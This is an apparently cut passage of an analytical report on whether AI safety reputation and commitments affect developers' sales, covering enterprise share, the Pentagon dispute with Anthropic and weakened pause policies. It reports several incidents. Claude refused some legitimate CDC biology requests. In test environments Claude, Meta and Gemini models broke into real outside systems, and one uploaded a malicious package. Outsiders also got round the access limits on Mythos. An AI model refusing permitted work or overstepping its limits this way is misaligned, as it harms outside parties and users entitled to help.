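Menlo estimates that Google's share of enterprise spending also grew, from 7% in 2023 to 21% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. Meta did not make similar gains. Its Llama models had 9% of enterprise use in mid-2025, and Menlo reported that the latest version had performed disappointingly in practice. The quality of these companies' models at the time predicts fairly well which of them gained share, while a ranking by safety reputation would not.

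The clearest sign that distrust reduces sales comes from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's models attracted worldwide attention in early 2025 but had just 1% of enterprise use that summer, and Menlo found that companies were reluctant to send their data to Chinese firms. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* later reported that businesses were trying cheap Chinese models for some tasks, but that this had not visibly hurt OpenAI or Anthropic.

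But this distrust seems to be about data. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes its Kimi models for anyone to run, and American hosting companies offer them on US servers with zero data retention. The coding company Cursor built one of its models on Kimi. Running a model on an American server protects the customer's files, but it doesn't change how carefully Moonshot tested the model for weapons misuse. Customers who accept this arrangement care about product trust and are apparently willing to overlook other safety concerns.

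### Why the figures can't isolate trust, and what could

At least five things might explain the sales of the six American developers: coding ability, distribution, price, a focus on businesses, and trust. With so few companies, several combinations of these explanations fit the data equally well. The causes can also affect one another. If a reputation for safety helps a company recruit, as Amodei argues, it may lead to better models and so to more sales.

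Researchers could learn more by tracking one developer's usage before and after a sudden change. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used OpenRouter's records to study the effects of new model releases. Some releases mainly took users from competing models and others mainly attracted new ones, and in each case usage settled within weeks. The same method would work for a safety announcement: if a developer dropped a safety commitment in a week when nobody launched a model or changed a price, any loss of users should appear quickly. However, OpenRouter's users can change models in minutes, so their behavior would be little guide to how a bank that takes months to change suppliers would respond.

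Ramp's figures by department make it possible to compare AI developers on work other than coding. Customer service and support grew from 0.8% of classified AI spending in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. If Anthropic also leads in that category, its coding ability can't fully explain its lead. A breakdown by industry would test the Salesforce manager's claim that finance and health care companies prefer Claude for its security. If the claim is true, Anthropic's lead should be larger among hospitals than among advertising agencies that use the same models for similar work.

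Anthropic could run the cleanest test of how much a safety measure reduces sales. Its June retention rule affected only customers with zero data retention, so the company could compare how quickly they and its other customers adopted Fable 5, allowing for banks and law firms being slower to adopt new software anyway. It could then check whether the gap closed after September, when it cut the price for both groups and relaxed the rule.

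## How customers reacted to incidents and disputes

In 2026 customers had several chances to reward or punish AI developers for their conduct on safety. Consumers loudly rewarded one developer's refusal, though perhaps only briefly. The American government, which reacted more strongly than any other customer, punished the developer for it. Most businesses kept buying from the developers they already preferred, and business adoption of AI kept rising that summer when models from several developers broke into real companies' systems.

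### How a before-and-after comparison works

An accident or a public refusal can change what people think of a developer. Researchers can compare the developer's sales, downloads, contracts or share price just before and after the event. They also need a second series that the event didn't affect, to account for changes that would have happened anyway. If Claude's downloads rise by 50% in a week when downloads of all chatbots rise by 20%, the event explains only about 30 percentage points of the rise.

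A rival app is a poor choice for that second series because each person who switches between the two apps counts twice. If 100 people leave ChatGPT for Claude, the difference between the apps' user numbers changes by 200.

Other events also make it hard to tell why sales changed. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers until the restrictions ended, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A drop in Anthropic's sales that month could be mistaken for anger about its new data-retention rule when the cause was that customers couldn't use the models.

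### The Pentagon dispute

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't directly see how the military used its models.

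In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for new terms that allowed "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. The weapons argument is partly about product quality, which a buyer might be expected to care about, while the surveillance argument concerns people who aren't part of the sale.

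Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February, and the next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts because of potential spying or sabotage.

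Anthropic sued in two courts under two different laws. The dates below come from the California court's order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
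| Main ruling | 27 August: the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | 25 September: upheld the designation by two votes to one |
| What followed | The government's appeal against the March ruling was on hold in August | 13 October: Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

The appeals court's majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk in its systems (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because that court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

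The government's case was largely about trust. According to the California court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining concern was that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments." Anthropic's principles therefore made it a less dependable supplier in the government's eyes. The court found no good evidence for this fear, but customers can switch suppliers over such a fear even without good evidence.

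The government also cited a 2025 incident in which the standard commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The refusals came from a safeguard against the misuse of biology, a subject the agency's staff have strong reasons to ask about. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

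### What consumers did

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified military work within hours of the ban. The next day, Saturday 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT nearly four times as often as on Friday, according to Sensor Tower data in Republic World (2026). Downloads of ChatGPT fell 13% that day and another 5% on Sunday. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store grew 775% on Saturday, while Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the country. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that more than a million people signed up for Claude on each day of the following week.

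Some of these numbers sound bigger than they are. If, for example, one ChatGPT user in a thousand deletes the app on a normal day, four times as many is still only four in a thousand.

Claude's popularity was already growing before the dispute peaked. Tech Digest reported that it had climbed steadily through February from outside the top 100 apps, and that paid subscriptions had more than doubled since the start of the year. Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign against advertising in chatbots also ran in February.

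DeepSeek's US downloads also rose, by 20% in one day after OpenAI's deal, according to Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026). Few people are likely to have installed a Chinese app to protest against surveillance. Some may have wanted any alternative to ChatGPT, and others may have heard rumors of a new DeepSeek model.

Even so, a gradual trend can't easily explain such a sharp jump in a single weekend. The jump is the best evidence that a developer can win customers by refusing uses that would harm other people, though it is less clear that the customers were responding to safety. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company," so downloading Claude was also a way to oppose him. The dispute also advertised Claude, because the public learned from it that the military considered Claude better than the alternatives.

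Most of the new users also brought Anthropic little revenue at first, because the app is free and the company earns most of its money from businesses. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

### What businesses did

The share of Ramp's business customers paying Anthropic rose from 24.4% in February to 30.6% in March, its largest monthly gain so far. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* concluded that businesses had "shrugged off" the government's threat. But the previous record gain was in February, almost all of which came before the ban. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic was by then already winning about 70% of first-time buyers who chose between it and OpenAI, and gave most of the credit to Claude Code. Anthropic's growth began before the dispute, though the dispute may have sped it up a little.

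OpenAI's share barely changed in March. It fell by 2.9 points in April, perhaps partly because companies that had decided to leave let their subscriptions run out. By July it was higher than before the Pentagon deal. If businesses did punish OpenAI for taking military work, the effect on its share lasted only a few months.

Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) found that 52% of the businesses paying either developer paid both, so most of them could have protested by moving work from one to the other without finding a new supplier. Ramp's adoption figures would not show this if a company kept both subscriptions. However, OpenAI's growing share of spending in the summer suggests that few companies moved work away from it for long.

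Ramp's figures for March also offer some evidence on whether cautious industries prefer Claude. Anthropic led OpenAI by six points in finance, which supports the Salesforce manager's claim about banks. But it led by nine points among information and software companies, and OpenAI led in every other sector except professional services, so presumably in health care too. This pattern fits a preference for coding tools better than a preference for security.

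Probably few of Ramp's customers sell to the Pentagon, so most had little to fear from the ban. Companies more exposed to it were more nervous. The California court found that defense contractors had begun to review their reliance on Claude and that many were looking to end it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports that more than 100 enterprise customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, and that a financial services company paused negotiations.

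These customers worried about what the government would do to them if they kept using Claude; they weren't saying that it was unsafe. A developer can therefore lose business customers over a refusal that impresses consumers, even business customers that agree with it.

### Government contracts, and what OpenAI gained

The Treasury, the State Department, NASA, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other government agencies stopped using Claude or suspended access to it within about a week.

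Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business* warned of "a death blow" if the ban reached companies that do business with the Pentagon.

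Anthropic's revenue reached about $17 billion in the third quarter. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million in total, or little more than one day of that revenue. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of the company's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

This doesn't prove the forecasts wrong, because they assumed that the ban would take full effect, and the California court blocked the wider measures after less than four weeks. Some losses may still come. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. The company also warned investors in its S-1 that it could still lose customers because of the dispute, as Nolan reported.

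OpenAI gained a contract that was also worth up to $200 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026), along with a position in classified work that may be worth more later. Consumers reacted badly to the deal for a few weeks. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer," and OpenAI didn't present the deal as giving up on safety. Amodei dismissed that layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. Outsiders couldn't check who was right, so even a customer who cared about military safeguards would have struggled to compare the two companies.

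Hegseth's remark about other vendors shows how competition can weaken a refusal. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic with little harm to itself because a rival was ready to take Anthropic's place. If Congress had banned both uses, no vendor could have offered them, and the Pentagon would have had no reason to end Anthropic's contract over them. A developer with firm limits therefore has a commercial reason to want such a law, but that reason comes from a customer's dislike of its caution.

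The refusal may have influenced AI workers more than buyers. A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. This fits Amodei's account of the race to the top, which depends mainly on recruitment.

### When models broke into real systems

The summer's incidents test whether customers punish safety lapses. In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during testing, and Amodei later used the episode to argue for pacing. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude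 Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Meta and Google had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies.

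Ramp's data show no general move away from OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies' shares of business customers rose slightly between July and October. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic's share of businesses still rose by 1.1 percentage points that month. Kharazian reported that its customers' spending on tokens grew by only 0.5%, compared with 2.1% for OpenAI, but OpenAI is an imperfect comparison because it had had its own break-in and was selling a popular new model.

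Comparing developers with one another would miss a loss of trust in all of them. By September, four of the six American developers had confirmed a break-in, so a worried customer couldn't avoid the problem by switching from OpenAI to Anthropic or Google. If the incidents had damaged trust in AI generally, as Bhopal damaged trust in chemical companies, some businesses should have stopped buying AI. But the share of Ramp's customers paying for any AI grew from 50.4% in March to 56.8% in October. It might have grown faster without the incidents, but the four risks to further growth in AI spending that Kharazian listed were all about money and demand, such as falling prices and weak adoption outside technology and finance.

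Begeek said in August that business customers switch easily based on performance, price and restrictions on data. The break-ins didn't directly affect any of these. The victims were mostly companies uninvolved in the customer's purchase, and the models had escaped from the developers' own tests, where no customer was using them. A bank might reasonably decide that its files were as safe as before. The incidents were therefore a fairly good test of whether buyers care about harm to outsiders, and there is little sign in the adoption figures that they do.

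These figures can't rule out a reaction among the largest customers. A big company may take months to leave a supplier, and it can demand new contract terms or outside tests without canceling. Ramp would record it as a paying customer throughout.

### Grok

xAI might seem the ideal test of a bad reputation, because Grok's antisemitic messages in 2025 were so public. But few businesses paid xAI at the time, so it had few business customers to lose. Its later growth can't show how many more would have come without the scandal.

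The share price is also weak evidence of how customers reacted. xAI's parent company went public only in June 2026, long after the antisemitic messages. Kharazian reported that investors marked down its shares in November, after Democrats swept the elections, because of Musk's relationship with the Trump administration. He thought they had probably overreacted, since he saw no evidence that businesses would buy less from xAI under a different government.

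### Share prices

Economists use event studies to measure how share prices react to incidents. As *Stock price reaction to power outages following extreme weather events* (2022) explains, they estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved and attribute the difference to the event. If a company's shares usually move by 1.5% when the market moves by 1%, and the market falls by 2% on the day of an accident, the shares would be expected to fall by 3%. If they fall by 5%, the difference, called the abnormal return, is −2%.

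*Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) applied this method to 126 cyber incidents at 48 companies. It added up the abnormal returns over three days around each incident, after adjusting for the overall market and for typical differences in returns between kinds of company, such as large and small ones.

Nobody appears to have published a similar study of AI incidents or AI laws, though the events would be easy to find. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the companies that supplied or used the systems involved, but compared them with what those companies disclosed to investors rather than with their share prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) did study share prices, but around the release of new models. Shares that tend to rise with AI use did especially well around those releases, so investors seem to react to news about what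 AI can do.

Such a study would be hard to do for the events of 2026. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares during the Pentagon dispute or the summer's break-ins. Google and Meta did, but they earn most of their money from businesses other than selling AI models. If selling AI models made up 5% of a company's value and an incident destroyed a tenth of that, its shares would fall by 0.5%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movement.

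Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the sale at a record $81.3 billion, so the unresolved Pentagon case didn't frighten investors away, though it may have lowered the price they were willing to pay. The shares fell by about 10% on their second day, but The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) described a wider fall in technology and chip stocks amid doubts about whether AI spending would pay off. Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) reported that they were below the offering price by 24 November. A few days of trading were not enough to estimate how the shares normally move, so an event study couldn't separate the effect of safety concerns from other influences on the price.

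### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The government can punish a developer whose safety claims turn out to be false, even if customers do not. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

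The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it doesn't need a new AI law. The agency may conclude that nobody was misled, but Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models.

If the FTC can penalize false safety claims, buyers no longer have to rely only on a seller's fear of losing future profits, as they do in Klein and Leffler's theory. But a developer that makes many detailed promises also gives the agency more to check, so the easiest way for it to protect itself is to promise less. A disclosure law would limit developers' ability to do that.

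## Whether developers kept their safety commitments under competition

Developers have begun to promise less. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each rewrote their policy on when to hold a model back, and each made how cautious it would be depend partly on what competitors do. They mostly kept the promises that turned out to do little harm to their business. They also held back a finished model a few times, usually for months at most and usually with some commercial benefit.

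### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to address disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted AI models into numbered safety levels, with stricter security and safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it made a catastrophe through misuse substantially more likely, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone.

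Anthropic promised that if a model became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, it would pause training or delay the release until the safeguards caught up. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already used, so a pause would at first cost Anthropic only new sales. But Anthropic now earns most of its revenue from recent models, so a long pause would be very expensive.

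Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its safety policy that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have dangerous models of its own, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

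Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, but would then have to press the US government for regulation. Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance. A critic complained in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that this left the judgment to a chief executive with a strong incentive to release models.

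The policy first affected a release in May 2025. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons, so it became the first model to need level 3 protections. Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed its level 3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It then released the model with classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

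Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, thinks the company would not have made its models so hard to manipulate without something like that policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he says the work required cooperation from many departments with other priorities. Anthropic's promise therefore changed what it did, at a cost the company later called reasonable.

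Anthropic was slower to act on a less noticed part of the 2023 policy, under which it or its customers should store conversations with level 3 models for at least 30 days, if necessary in the customer's own cloud account. Customers with zero data retention used such models for about a year without keeping these records. This may not have broken the policy in force by then, because version 2.0 had replaced many specific safeguards with general standards. When Anthropic demanded storage in June 2026, customers objected, and the system it designed with them was close to what it had described in 2023.

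### The 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its level 3 protections in the first group and put protection against the best-equipped attackers in the second, which it said it could not commit to alone. It also began publishing Risk Reports on the overall danger from its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which it grades itself.

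Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

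Anthropic still promises to delay, but only when it is ahead or when its competitors are careful too. If it clearly leads in developing a model that could automate the work of top research teams, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the model won't cause a catastrophe. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. If only one competitor has a better safeguard, Anthropic will try to match it but may not wait.

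Karnofsky wanted "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain," because measures that hurt the business a lot and reduce risk only a little can turn people against safety work. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach the next levels within two years. Most people understood those levels to require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve that in time without slowing down drastically, perhaps by pausing for years. Anthropic dropped the promise when keeping it seemed likely to become very expensive, but before it had to choose between pausing and breaking it.

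Version 3.0 similarly raised the threshold for AI that does AI research. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic (2026) had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the old threshold, the level of an entry-level researcher, but said it was becoming hard to be confident of this. Crossing the old threshold would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had, however, already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

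Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed with Time that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge. Chris Painter directs METR, the research group that first proposed such policies. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, he liked the new reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which Anthropic, without a clear line, might accept a little more danger each time.

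Engadget linked the change to pressure from the Pentagon because Hegseth met Amodei on the day it took effect, but the timing was probably a coincidence. Karnofsky had been pushing for the new policy for about a year, and the Pentagon's demands did not concern the policy's rules on pausing.

A legal explanation is also possible. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). This gives developers a reason to write frameworks that are hard to violate. But a million dollars is trivial for Anthropic, and it uses a separate document to meet its legal duties.

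Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to see it as more honest than leaving in place a promise the company probably would have broken. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, for instance by requiring its board to approve the release of very capable models. They also argued that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes that no developer can be careful alone under competition.

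One customer, an engineer, felt betrayed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. In Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, he wrote that he had recommended Anthropic by name partly because of that promise. He pointed out that the promise existed when investors valued the company at about $4 billion and was gone when they valued it at $380 billion. He did not claim that the money caused the change, and the comparison can't show that it did, because the models were also getting closer to the thresholds.

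Ramp's figures show no sign that many business customers felt the same way, since Anthropic kept gaining customers in March. However, Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms two days after weakening its policy, so some customers who disliked the policy change may have stayed because of the refusal.

The goals that replaced the promise have had some effect. By April, Anthropic had completed one of them, an internal study of how storing more customer data could improve its safeguards. Two months later, it introduced the retention rule that reduced some customers' use of Fable 5. The company was therefore still willing to annoy customers for safety without a binding promise.

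Outside reviewers have been less satisfied with the Risk Reports. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic's first report neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. In October, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk reporting and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." A poor review embarrasses Anthropic but doesn't oblige it to delay anything.

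### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the others

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. OpenAI promised not to release a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, and not to continue developing one whose risk remained "critical." In April 2025 it added a clause allowing it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

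These conditions make the clause stricter than it sounds, but they still let a careless competitor influence OpenAI's standards. If the competitor had no safeguards, OpenAI could have fairly light ones and still be more protective. It could also argue that lightening its safeguards added little risk, since criminals could already use the competitor's model.

In May 2024, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company said it would pause development or release, or take other protective steps, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both suggested that, without regulation, no company could slow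 down alone.

xAI was late even to make a promise. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would revise it within three months, but took about six. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), by a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks, found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. It also found that Meta had weakened or dropped its pledge to pause, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

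Anthropic (2026) credits its safety policy with starting a race to the top, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar ones. Dubach (2026) replies in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from governments could explain the similarity. Most of the 12 developers with such policies published them after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where companies promised governments that they would. OpenAI adopted its policy before the summit, so Anthropic's influence is more plausible in that case.

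Developers that copy one another's promises may also copy the exceptions. Anthropic added its broader exception for competitors in 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added theirs in 2025. Nobody has shown that the two companies were following Anthropic, but Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use version 3.0 as an excuse to promise less.

The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Competition for defense contracts gave developers a commercial reason to drop these restrictions, though Anthropic later refused to drop its last two.

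### How outsiders score the promises

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 developers' written safety commitments on 65 criteria, such as whether a developer states how much risk it will accept. The criteria were drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. A developer that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%. Each of those practices was already in some developer's framework, so the others can't easily claim that adopting it would be commercially impossible.

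Commitments had already weakened by the time the study came out in December 2025, before version 3.0. Earlier that year, SaferAI had rated Anthropic at 35%, OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower than in October 2024. Stelling and colleagues also found that several developers measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any one company appearing reckless.

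These scores concern written commitments, and a developer may do more or less than it has written. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead scored the conduct of 16 companies against promises made to the Biden administration from July 2023 onwards, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

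The researchers counted only public evidence, so a company that protects its model weights well but says nothing about it would also get a zero. Nobody can yet score companies on the newer White House Accord this way, because its first deadline is 31 December 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's index rates nine companies, not including Microsoft, on both their documents and their conduct. Its 37 indicators include test results, whistleblower policies and positions on legislation. Seven outside experts graded the evidence available by 3 June 2026, and the institute averaged their grades.

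| Developer | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |

The weakest area across the industry was "existential safety", which means preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The grades partly reflect the institute's own views, since one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized.

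Anthropic kept its C+ and first place in the index after dropping the promise to pause, so a buyer who wanted the most careful developer would still have had reason to choose it, even though it had become less strict. When all the leading companies weaken their promises at about the same time, customers can't punish any of them by switching to another. The index is also a poor guide to sales, since xAI received an F in a year when it was quickly winning business customers.

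### Holding back finished models

Some of the most commercially damaging restraint came before any of these policies. Perrigo (2024) reported in Time, in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, that Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but kept it for internal safety tests, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known name in AI. Anthropic seems to have gained little commercially from the delay, apart from a story that later helped its reputation.

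Google was cautious for a more commercial reason. It had also built a chatbot before ChatGPT, and CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that wrong answers would harm Google's reputation more than a startup's. Google announced a public chatbot less than two months later. Concern for product trust had kept Google from releasing a chatbot while no competitor had one, but it did not delay the company for long after ChatGPT came out.

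The best-known recent case is Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model could find thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and write working attacks on them without human help. The Future of Life Institute put the cost at as little as $50 per run. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and gave it to selected organizations (about 40, according to Tech Trenches) through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software first.

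In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, and in April it voluntarily withheld a model. No written promise appears to have required it to withhold the model, since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research, but none for hacking. These decisions suggest that Anthropic's written commitments are a poor guide to how cautious it will be.

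Withholding Mythos cost Anthropic sales for about two months, until it released Fable 5. The company has since warned investors in its S-1 that safety precautions may slow its capability gains. But the restriction had commercial advantages. Anthropic could build closer relationships with large organizations it hoped to sell to, and calling a model too dangerous to release is a memorable way to advertise its capabilities. The restriction also protected existing customers, who would have been among the victims if criminals had used the model to attack common software.

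Anthropic may also have been far enough ahead of competitors that a two-month delay would lose it few customers. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Mythos' ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. This fits version 3.0, in which Anthropic promises to wait mainly when it leads.

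Tech Trenches mentions a more cynical theory, that Anthropic exaggerated the danger to raise its value before selling shares, but its author says he can't prove it. Epoch AI's findings are evidence that the danger was not invented, even if Anthropic also benefited from the attention. Tech Trenches also reports that an unauthorized group got around the restriction on the day of the announcement by using a contractor's access to Mythos.

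OpenAI has delayed models too. In 2019 it released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages over several months because it feared misuse. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed a model that anyone could download and run, saying OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and could not take the model back once it was out. The company released it in early August. Since the model was free, the delay of a few weeks cost little revenue. Limiting Astra's hacking abilities, which OpenAI hoped to sell to defenders, probably cost the company more.

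The government imposed some delays, so the developers deserve no credit for restraint in those cases. Export restrictions took Fable 5 off sale in June, and the Future of Life Institute reported that the government later applied similar restrictions to OpenAI's Sol model.

Microsoft has proposed limits on how its models behave rather than on when it sells them. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes a draft published in September that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than work around a rule.

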